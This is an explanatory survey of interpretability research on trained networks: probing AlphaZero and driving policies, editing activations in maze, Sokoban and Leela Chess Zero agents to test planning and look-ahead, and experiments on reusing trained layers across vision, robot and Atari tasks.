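*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough probing study of a game-playing network, covering every layer and the whole of training. McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people use to think about chess, defining a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that rates positions by adding up hand-written scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. They wrote 116 more, including forks, pins, contested files and pawn structure.

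The main body of the network has 20 layers, each with 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. The researchers computed these for positions from human games, usually 100,000 for fitting a probe and 30,000 for testing it. With so many activations, an ordinary linear probe could easily fit accidents of the sample. They therefore chose the weights w and constant b that minimise

(1/N) Σ_n (w · z_n + b − c_n)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|),

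where z_n is the layer's activation vector for position n and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets most weights to zero, so each probe can draw on only a small part of the layer. For test positions with concept values c_n, predictions ĉ_n and average c̄, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ_n (c_n − ĉ_n)² / Σ_n (c_n − c̄)².

Perfect prediction gives 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used a similar score based on accuracy, in which guessing gives 0.

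They included two of the usual controls by probing the raw board and probing for random numbers. Many concepts were easier to predict from hidden layers than from the board. They also probed versions of the network saved throughout training, and the earliest of these serve roughly as an untrained baseline.

At first, probes could hardly predict Stockfish's total score for a position. Their r² began to rise after 16,000 of the million training steps. From 64,000 steps on, it exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, and it levelled off at about 128,000. Probes for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

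The total score is less impressive than it looks. AlphaZero learns to estimate who will win, and Stockfish's total is another estimate of who is winning, so any network that does its job well must contain something correlated with it. More specific concepts are better evidence. Probes could tell whether the player to move was in check, whether they could capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent was threatening mate in one move. Accuracy on the mate threat kept rising through the layers. To recognise one, the network has to work out the opponent's possible moves and their consequences, which McGrath and colleagues took as a sign that it looks at least one move ahead without the search. (Later experiments on Leela Chess Zero went further by intervening on its activations.)

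The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from a handful of concepts, to see when each one mattered. Material began to matter first, at about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. When they used only the differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the values that beginners learn for each piece. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network also went from treating all opening moves about equally to preferring the standard ones. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), suggests "a critical period of rapid knowledge acquisition". The timing is consistent with the idea that the concepts improved the play, but so many things improved in that period that it is weak evidence for any particular link.

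### Concepts that fade and concepts that never appear

In well-trained networks, probes could read Stockfish's scores for threats, material and material imbalance best in an early layer, and much less well after that. The network may compute these scores as intermediate steps and discard them once later layers have used them. Or the information may still be there in a more complicated form that a sparse linear probe can't read. The probe results are consistent with both explanations.

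The last hidden layer gives an incomplete picture of what a network computes. McGrath and colleagues raised this objection to maps of last-layer activations, such as those Mnih and Zahavy's teams drew for Atari agents, and it also applies to the Atari probes. Probing AlphaZero only near its outputs might have suggested that it represented threats poorly. Atari networks have far fewer layers, so there may be less to find in the earlier ones, but neither Atari study tested this.

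The opposite pattern, a steady rise with depth, also has a partly mechanical cause. Each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares. The first layer has one convolution and each later layer has two, so information about a bishop seven squares away can't reach the square it attacks before the fourth layer. This alone would make threat probes improve over the early layers.

A few concepts scored near zero everywhere, and others stayed low even at their best. One example is the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop. Most of these concepts concerned pawns, and the penalty on the probe's weights is a likely cause. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, and they stand on many different squares, so a probe needs many activations to track them, which the penalty discourages. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network with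 one unit per square that is active if a queen on that square can be captured. Together the units contain all the information, but a sparse probe would keep only those for the squares where queens are most often captured.

A low score can also reflect a real difference between the network's evaluation and the concept's definition. The researchers examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total was most wrong. In all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search plays exchanges out before applying the formula. The probe erred because AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the hanging queen into account.

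McGrath and colleagues claim only a correlation between human concepts and AlphaZero's activations. A probe that predicts a concept on new positions may be detecting the concept or something that nearly always accompanies it, and the two are hard to separate in chess. If a queen is pinned to its own king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so no change to the board removes only the pin. Changing the activations instead could put the network into a state that never occurs in play. Even a causal result would not show what reward alone can teach, because AlphaZero also learns from its search.

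### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe needs a concept that someone has already defined, so it can't find anything that people don't know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, started from AlphaZero's decisions instead. For a given position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several lines that it rejects. They looked for the sparsest direction v in a layer for which

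v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

at every step t, where z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations along the preferred line and a rejected one. The idea is that AlphaZero prefers the line because it has more of something, and v points towards that something. (If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) They checked the method on labelled concepts. Directions for the pieces on the board satisfied 99% of the constraints on new positions, and those for Stockfish's concepts 76%.

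Most of the directions they found this way were useless or familiar, so they filtered them. They used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Then, for each candidate direction, they took an earlier version that rarely found AlphaZero's move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Finally, they kept only directions that activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than activations from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

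Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 only to provoke a pawn move, then withdrew it to e3. The grandmaster had played it to e3 at once, and afterwards called AlphaZero's version clever. Going by the published percentages, the four found 13 of 52 moves before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards. The biggest gain was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 to 7 out of 16.

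The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), presents this as a transfer of knowledge that only the machine had. It shows convincingly that AlphaZero's layers contain something that strong players often miss. It is less certain that the players learned the particular concepts. All four saw AlphaZero's lines, so there was no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned a more general habit, such as considering odd-looking quiet moves, that would have helped with any of the puzzles.

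The training of the earlier version is perhaps better evidence of what the hidden layers encode than the human study. After training on positions showing a concept, the earlier version improved more on new positions showing that concept than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers also pushed AlphaZero's activations along directions for known strategic themes. This could make it solve more puzzles on those themes, so at least some of the directions affect its moves.

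### Driving policies

Recent work has moved from games to driving, where it matters more how each network learned. Many driving and robot policies copy recorded behaviour, which is supervised learning even though the network chooses actions. Probes on such policies say nothing about reward. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, probed both kinds. One policy learned with PPO in a simulator, and another learned by imitating recorded human drivers. (A third model, SMART, also learned by imitation.)

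The probes had to predict which of 64 cells in a grid around the car a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The researchers reported how much better the probes did on hidden layers than on the raw input, which already lists the vehicles around the car.

Both policies' layers improved on the raw input. With little training data, the reward-trained policy gained more at every time horizon. With 10,000 training scenes, its lead was much smaller, but its gain held up better for predictions further into the future. This is some of the most direct evidence that a policy trained by reward can encode as much about its surroundings as one trained on human examples.

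The comparison isn't quite even, because the imitating policy receives five snapshots at once and the reward-trained policy receives only one. A vehicle's movement is easier to read from five snapshots, so the imitating policy's layers may improve less on the raw input. Raw input is also a weaker control than an untrained network.

With more training, the reward-trained policy drove better, covering 99% of the distance to its goal with far fewer collisions than the imitating one. But Jeon and colleagues found that it gradually emphasised its own path over the vehicles around it, much as the Atari agents kept the information they needed to score. Before near-collisions, the driving policies often failed to predict the dangerous vehicle's movement in time. Near-collisions are rare in recorded traffic, so a policy can earn almost all of the available reward without representing them well.

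## Changing an agent's activations and watching its behaviour

A driving policy's hidden layers may encode where the next car will be without that information affecting the steering. To test whether an agent uses such information, researchers change its activations and see whether it behaves differently. The most thorough work of this kind concerns three networks: one that finds its way through mazes, one that pushes boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, and one that plays chess.

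### Adding vectors and patching activations

In the earlier notation, a network split at one layer computes T(R(x)), where R(x) is the layer's activations. The interventions in this section change those activations but none of the weights.

The simplest intervention adds a vector v to the activations, so that the network computes T(R(x) + αv) instead of T(R(x)), where α sets the strength. The vector can be a probe's weights for an answer, since adding them to the activations raises the probe's score for that answer. It can also be the difference between the activations for two inputs. If adding the direction for "cheese in the top left" sends the agent to the top left, the later layers must respond to that direction.

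In activation patching, researchers run the network on an input x and on an altered input x′. They then rerun it on x, but replace some of the activations, such as those for a single unit or a single square of a board, with their values from x′. If the output changes, the replaced activations must have carried information that distinguishes the two inputs and that the later layers use. Researchers often measure the effect as the change in the log odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer.

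Both methods can mislead. A large enough change will disturb any network, so an experiment needs a control, such as a random vector of the same length. It also needs a prediction of what the agent will do after the edit. The experiments that edited the CoinRun agent's weights and Othello-GPT's representation of the board included such predictions. An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because another part of the network may hold a second copy of the information.

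### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 random mazes. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner instead.

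The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the two separate at some square, the fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple model using three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even when the walking distance was the same, so the agent seems to respond to how close the cheese appears on the screen.

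About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. By looking at pictures of these grids, the researchers found 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese when they moved it. They then patched all 11 channels with activations from another maze. If the cheese lay somewhere else in that maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it lay in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, although the 11% shows that they also carry something else about the maze. (We shouldn't expect 100% in the first case, since cheese in a new place often calls for the same move.)

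They also found that setting one activation in one channel to 5.5, out of 32,768 activations in the layer, often made the agent walk to the matching region and ignore the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps leading there. In 13 × 13 mazes this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, the chance of following a ten-step path without a detour is under 3%. Results varied widely between squares, and those far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to target. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also encode the cheese's position.

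The "cheese vector" is the difference between the layer's activations with the cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner changed the agent's behaviour when the researchers added it, but not when they subtracted it. If each vector simply set how strongly the agent pursued a goal, both adding and subtracting it should have had an effect. Perhaps a network that has already detected the cheese does not respond to more of the same signal.

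The experiments by Mini and colleagues support the claim that the middle of the network encodes where the cheese is and that later layers often send the agent there. This is a narrower claim than their description of the 11 channels as goal representations. A follow-up studied an agent that collects keys and gems, which is a harder case because the agent has more than one kind of object to pursue.

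### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

The cheese is visible in the input, so a network only has to recognise it, whereas a plan is not in the input. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent can learn to plan from reward alone. Their agent played a box-pushing game with no search and no model of the rules. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and it lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each step. They trained it for 250 million steps with a method that learns a policy and a value estimate together. It then solved 97.3% of new levels.

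The network has three recurrent layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. It runs all three layers three times before each move. If i_t encodes the board at step t and s is the state of the layers, then

s_(t,0) = s_(t−1), and s_(t,n) = f(i_t, s_(t,n−1)) for n = 1, 2, 3.

Every pass, called a "tick", uses the same weights. The state after the third tick determines the move and carries over to the next step. Earlier work had found that agents of this type solve more levels if they must first stand still for a few steps. That looks like planning, but it could have other causes.

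Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might store its plan square by square. For each square, one set of probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both sets chose from five answers, the four directions and "never". The researchers could assign the correct labels only after the episode had ended, because they depend on what the agent goes on to do. The smallest probes used the 32 activations at the square itself and had 160 weights. Larger ones used a 3 × 3 patch. The table shows the average of the reported F1 scores for the five answers.

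| What the probe predicts, and from what | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps, from one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's steps, from a 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box pushes, from one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box pushes, from a 3 × 3 patch | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The gap is large, but the raw board is a weak baseline. Each square of the raw board contains only information about that square, while the activations at a square already combine information from across the board. An untrained network would be a fairer baseline because its activations would also combine some of this information. The nearest substitute is a series of probes on versions of the agent saved every million transitions. Their scores rose mostly within the first 50 million transitions, so the agent learned most of what the probes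 decode.

The team also tested whether the agent encodes its plan as a list of its next ten actions. Probes with access to a whole layer predicted those actions only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent seems to encode where it will go, square by square, but not when it will make each move.

### Making the agent take the long way

To test whether the agent uses these notes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at each square of the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent itself in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. Each set of 200 was made by rotating and reflecting 25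 designs. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over five sets of vectors.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors of similar length diverted the agent's path surprisingly often. In the third layer, five sets of them succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one set succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Random vectors may have worked so often because the edit covers the whole short route, where almost any disturbance could divert the agent. They hardly ever diverted a box's path, so the 80.6% for box paths is better evidence than the 98.8% for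 agent paths.

Another experiment rules out mere disturbance more clearly, because the intervention improved the agent's play, which random damage is unlikely to do. The researchers built 200 levels in which one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor, and without intervention the agent did this every time. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or the vector for pushing the first box out of the way, let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed.

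### Why standing still helps

Holding the agent still for five steps gives it 15 extra ticks. Bush and colleagues applied their probes after every tick and found that, in all three layers, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did.

Corridor length varied across a set of levels like the ones with the trap. The agent solved at least half of the levels without any extra time when the corridors were two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when they were fourteen squares long. The decoded plans suggest that the agent needed this time to extend its planned path backwards from the far end of the corridor. Its intended first push changed when the path reached the entrance, which took more ticks in a longer corridor.

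Other pictures of decoded plans show paths growing forwards from boxes, several paths growing at once, and the agent dropping a route that turns out to be blocked. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. These are selected examples from hand-built levels, and are the study's main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans as well as forming them. Showing how it evaluates them requires examining the network's weights.

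### How the weights extend a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did this for another agent with the same architecture, trained for 2 billion steps. They didn't need probes, because 59 of the 96 channels in the agent's three layers hold parts of the plan directly. The researchers call these path channels. A high activation in a "box right" channel at a square means the agent will push a box to the right from that square. Individual units are meaningful in this agent, much like the object features in the CoinRun agent.

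Small sets of weights connect these channels and build the plan. As a sketch, let r(x) be the "box right" activation at column x of one row. Leaving out the gates of the recurrent layers, each update does roughly this:

r(x) ← r(x) + a·r(x−1) + b·r(x+1) + c(x).

The term c(x) comes from the board and is positive next to boxes and targets. The weight a then extends a path to the right from a box, and b extends one back to the left from a target. Each update extends the path by one square, which is why long corridors need more ticks. The weights between channels, which let a path turn, are smaller, so the agent prefers to go straight when it can.

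At a wall, c(x) is negative. The weights that extend a path also carry this negative value back along it, and the path disappears until another one can take its place. Where two paths compete at a square, the channels for different directions suppress each other and only the stronger path remains. Separate long-term channels store pushes that the agent will make later from the same square, so these don't interfere. The remaining box path then feeds the channels for the agent's movement, which feed a few channels that hold only the next action.

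To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier ticks while letting them respond to the current board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. They also forced the negative activations near a wall to be positive. In the example they describe, the agent then failed to drop the blocked path and planned a route through the wall.

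The account also made a less obvious prediction, that the agent should choose whichever path connects first, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. Length should matter only because short paths usually connect sooner. The researchers started the network with two unfinished paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares from completion. The agent chose the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one.

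Editing the channels also controlled the agent better than editing along probe directions. Over 10,000 moves, the researchers tried to make the agent take a particular action it would not have chosen. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for box probes. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that probes give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The 20.7% doesn't contradict the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues report, because their test used a different network, edited the activations for many squares at once, and counted whole routes in levels designed to offer a choice.

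Four more networks, trained from different random weights, developed similar channels and connections. The explanation does not yet cover how the agent decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no good reason, and 21 channels remain unlabelled. Researchers studying the curve detectors in InceptionV1 could replace the learned weights with handwritten ones, which is a stricter test of an explanation. However, a plan that spreads across a whole board is much more complicated to explain than a curve.

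### Other architectures and another game

The recurrent layers suit Sokoban unusually well, because they keep separate activations for each square and pass information mostly between neighbours. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated parts of their study on other networks. After 100 million transitions, an agent with one layer and nine ticks solved 84.9% of new levels, and one with nine layers and a single tick solved 94.2%. In both cases, probes could decode the agent's plans, and editing its activations could redirect it.

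In the nine-layer agent, probes for box pushes worked well in layers 6 to 8 and were slightly better in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits to a box's path were much more effective in layer 6. The later layers probably still contain the plan after the network has stopped revising it. Choosing the layer with the best probe is therefore not a reliable way to find where a network makes its decision.

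They also trained a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network without recurrence, for 250 million transitions. It keeps no memory between steps, so it can't gain anything from standing still. Its plans instead improved from layer to layer. Probes for box pushes became more accurate until about layer 10 of 24, and those for the agent's steps until about layer 16. Edits worked very well in the first layer, where the probes were less accurate. The researchers show the plan at each layer for four levels, and in two of them the network had a successful plan by layer 10.

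In Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze and avoids ghosts, the evidence is much weaker. Probes for the agent's whole future path found little. Probes for its next 16 steps did better, perhaps because the agent plans only as far as a nearby pill or an edible ghost. These experiments did not edit the agent's activations, so they show at most that short plans can be decoded. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an environment without Sokoban's grid and local rules.

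### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network looks ahead without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It has a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can patch one square at a time.

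In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook checkmates on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the knight doesn't go there.

For every puzzle, they made an altered position by moving one piece, or by adding or removing a pawn, so that the winning first move was no longer good. They then ran the network on the original position and patched in one square's activations from the altered position. In early layers, patching had the largest effect at the altered square. In late layers, it had the largest effect at the square where the first move lands, because the network reads its output from there. In between, patching the square where the third move lands also had a large effect.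 In layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

For each puzzle, the researchers also took the largest effect among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. It averaged 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% only to about 37%. Choosing the largest of 61 effects makes the effect of the comparison squares look larger, so the difference is convincing.

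They then traced how this information reaches the first move. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, each of which has a weight for every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often connected the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the weight between these two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million weights in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

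Other heads each follow the movement of one type of piece. Knight heads, for example, connect squares a knight's move apart. If the third move was a knight move, the researchers blocked the knight heads from carrying information away from the square where the knight landed, and they did the same with rooks and bishops. In 60% of the puzzles with more than three moves, this reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect. This suggests that the network computes what a piece could do after a future move.

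The head in layer 12 also suggested the form of a probe. Let h_y be the activations at square y and t₁ the square where the first move lands. The probe gives each square the score

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_(t₁),

where U and V are matrices that it learns, and then picks the square with the highest score as the landing square of the third move. It was right in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Together with the patching results, this shows that the network encodes a move two turns ahead and uses it.

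### The puzzles that passed the filter

These figures describe a small and unusual selection of positions. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept only those that met three conditions:

- A much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, gave no more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves.
- Leela gave at least 50% to every one of those moves.
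- The weaker network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. The first condition removes positions that simple pattern recognition can solve. The second removes puzzles the network fails to solve, since it can't be expected to represent a solution it misses. The third condition ensures that the opponent's reply is nearly forced, because otherwise the third move would depend on the reply.

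These conditions are sensible for finding look-ahead if it exists. The researchers chose them by inspecting a few puzzles, without tuning them to any result about the network's activations. But the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. The 92% figure in particular depends on there being one forced line that the network gets right.

The filter also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. Where the two squares differed, nearly all the effects were weaker, and the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of its head. Some of what Jenner and colleagues found may therefore reflect how the network handles sacrifices more than how it looks ahead in general. They also followed only the best line in each puzzle, so it remains unclear whether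 the network compares several lines.

### Longer lines and lost solutions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied both questions in the same network. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In type 112, for example, the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another. The head in layer 12 was very important for type 112 and much less important for the other types. Different heads mattered when all three moves landed on the same square, and no single head mattered much when they landed on three different squares.

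In longer puzzles, patching the activations at the fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice of first move in most puzzle types. The effect was strong in type 11223, where each of the opponent's replies lands on the square the player has just moved to, and almost absent in type 11233. Probes predicted the seventh move's landing square poorly, though better than probes on a network with random weights. The network seems to look about seven moves ahead at most, four by the player and three by the opponent.

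Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Corrupting the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, so it seems to consider more than one line. The results still depend strongly on the type of puzzle, which suggests a set of partly specialised mechanisms. The Sokoban agent's method is more uniform, since the same few connections extend every path.

Jenner filtered out every puzzle that the network fails, but some of these failures are informative too. Sandmann and colleagues found positions where the winning move appears in Leela's middle layers and the last layers discard it. Testing only the final move in these positions would suggest that the network never found the answer.

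### How directly each case bears on reward

The Sokoban agents are the best evidence about learning from reward. They were never shown what a good plan looks like, and the plan is not visible in the input, so they must have learned to construct it. But their reward was fairly generous, with a point for each box on a target, and most of the evidence comes from an architecture that suits the game. The ResNet results suggest that this architecture isn't essential, at least within Sokoban.

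The maze agent comes second. Its training signal was even simpler, a single reward at the end of each maze, but the channels that researchers edited track a visible object. Even an untrained convolutional network might have channels that respond to the cheese. Training on reward clearly added the connection from those channels to the agent's movements.

Leela comes last, although it is the most capable of the three. Its developers trained the version used in all these patching experiments by supervised learning on the results of an earlier model's tree search, not on its own games. That search looks ahead by design, so training a network to reproduce its results in one pass strongly favours learning some look-ahead.

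## Reusing trained layers on new tasks

Editing an agent's activations shows which features it uses on its own task. Researchers test whether those features would help on another task by moving the layers that compute them into a new network.

Researchers first train a network on task A. They then build a second network of the same design for task B, copy the first n layers from the trained network, and give the remaining layers random weights. The copied layers can stay frozen while the rest learn task B, which tests whether the copied layers are good enough as they are. They can also be trained further on task B, which is known as fine-tuning and tests only whether they are a good starting point.

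Interpreting either result requires two comparisons. Comparing with a network that learns task B from scratch shows whether copying layers helped at all, and comparing with a network that has n frozen random layers shows how much of the success comes from the architecture.

### Splitting ImageNet in two

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014). The researchers divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network much like AlexNet on each half. These base networks classified 62.5% of new images correctly. For each n from 1 to 7, the researchers then copied the first n layers, froze them and retrained the rest.

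A drop in accuracy after such a transplant has two possible causes. The copied features may be too specific to task A. But the layers of the original network also learned together, and new upper layers may fail to find weights that fit the frozen ones as well as the old weights did. To separate the causes, the researchers also copied layers from the network trained on B, froze them, and retrained the rest on B again. If BnB is this control and AnB the real transplant, the total loss of accuracy splits into

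acc(base) − acc(AnB) = [acc(base) − acc(BnB)] + [acc(BnB) − acc(AnB)].

The features in the first bracket come from the right task, so any loss there must come from breaking up layers that had adapted to each other. The second bracket is the loss from features specific to A. The table shows the loss compared with the base network.

| Frozen layers (n) | Copied from B itself | Copied from A | Random |
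|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None | Almost none | Grows quickly |
| 3 | Some | Slight | Accuracy near chance |
| 4–5 | Largest | Larger, mostly from broken co-adaptation | Accuracy near chance |
| 6–7 | Almost none | About 8 points by layer 7, mostly from specific features | Accuracy near chance |

The first layer's edge and colour filters are therefore general, and so is the second layer. The drop in performance at the middle layers is more surprising, since it appears even when the task stays the same. The drop disappears again near the output, probably because one or two layers are easy to relearn.

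A random split leaves several kinds of cat in each half, which makes transfer easy. When the researchers instead put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other, the loss at the last copied layer grew from 8 to 25 percentage points. Even these layers did much better than random ones. (The network with three random layers failed to train at all, so a better set-up might narrow that gap.)

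Fine-tuning turned the loss in accuracy into a gain. Networks that started from layers trained on the other half were on average 1.6 points more accurate than networks trained from scratch, and 2.1 points more accurate if they kept at least five layers. Longer training doesn't explain this, because networks that restarted from their own layers and trained for just as long did not improve in the same way.

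### Vision networks since then

Later work confirmed that frozen features work best on similar images. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) retrained only the output layer of an ImageNet network to recognise 200 species of bird, and it got 35.1% of test images wrong. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced this to 21.0%. On a collection of common objects, which is closer to ImageNet, the errors were 6.2% and 4.6%. They also found that as the original training went on, the features transferred better at first and then worse, although accuracy on ImageNet kept rising.

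In 2026, researchers who reuse vision networks for robots mostly start from networks trained without labels. DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, is a common choice. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports 97.0% success on a set of robot tasks when DINOv2 keeps training along with the rest of the policy, and 77.2% when its weights are frozen. A network trained in full from random weights does about as well as the frozen one (78.1%).

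Frozen features can still be enough if the policy receives separate features for each patch of the image. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, used such features to train robot arms by reinforcement learning, because a single vector summarizing the whole image was not enough for precise work. They compared seven frozen networks on inserting a peg into a hole. The best was a small version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with 82.2% success in simulation and 66.7% on a real robot. The next two scored about 73% in simulation but only 3.3% and 10.0% on the real robot. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did not make the top three. Testing transfer in one simulator can evidently miss most of the difference between two sets of features.

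### Transfer between Atari games

Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, applied Yosinski's design to Rainbow agents playing Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. They copied two or four of each network's five layers and either froze or fine-tuned the copies. They ran each combination three times, including transfers from a game to itself.

The benefit of copying layers depended mostly on the game the agent was learning. In Krull, copied layers usually helped. Agents with four frozen layers from an earlier Krull agent learned faster and scored higher than agents trained from scratch. In Berzerk, copied layers made little difference, even when they came from an expert Berzerk agent. In River Raid, no agent with four frozen layers learned a useful policy. Layers from Berzerk helped in Krull, but not the other way round.

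*On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks* (Fayek, Cavedon and Wu, 2018) found that transfer can be asymmetric between supervised image classifiers, as it can in reinforcement learning. Layers trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles worked fairly well for reading house numbers, but layers trained on house numbers worked worse for classifying the animals and vehicles, even though they had been trained on about thirteen times as many images.

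The River Raid result is stranger, because some agents received four layers from an expert at the same game. They only had to learn the output layer, and the expert's own output weights were a solution. Training did not find those weights or any that were nearly as good. This weakens Tyo and Lipton's conclusion that the whole difficulty of Berzerk lies in learning a policy rather than a representation. If an agent can fail to benefit from features that are known to be sufficient, then the lack of benefit in Berzerk is little evidence about the features.

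Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, ran a larger study with two relatives of DQN, called DQV and DDQN, on ten Atari games each. They replaced the output layer with a random one, fine-tuned the whole network on another game, and compared the areas under the two learning curves:

r = (area with transfer − area from scratch) / area from scratch.

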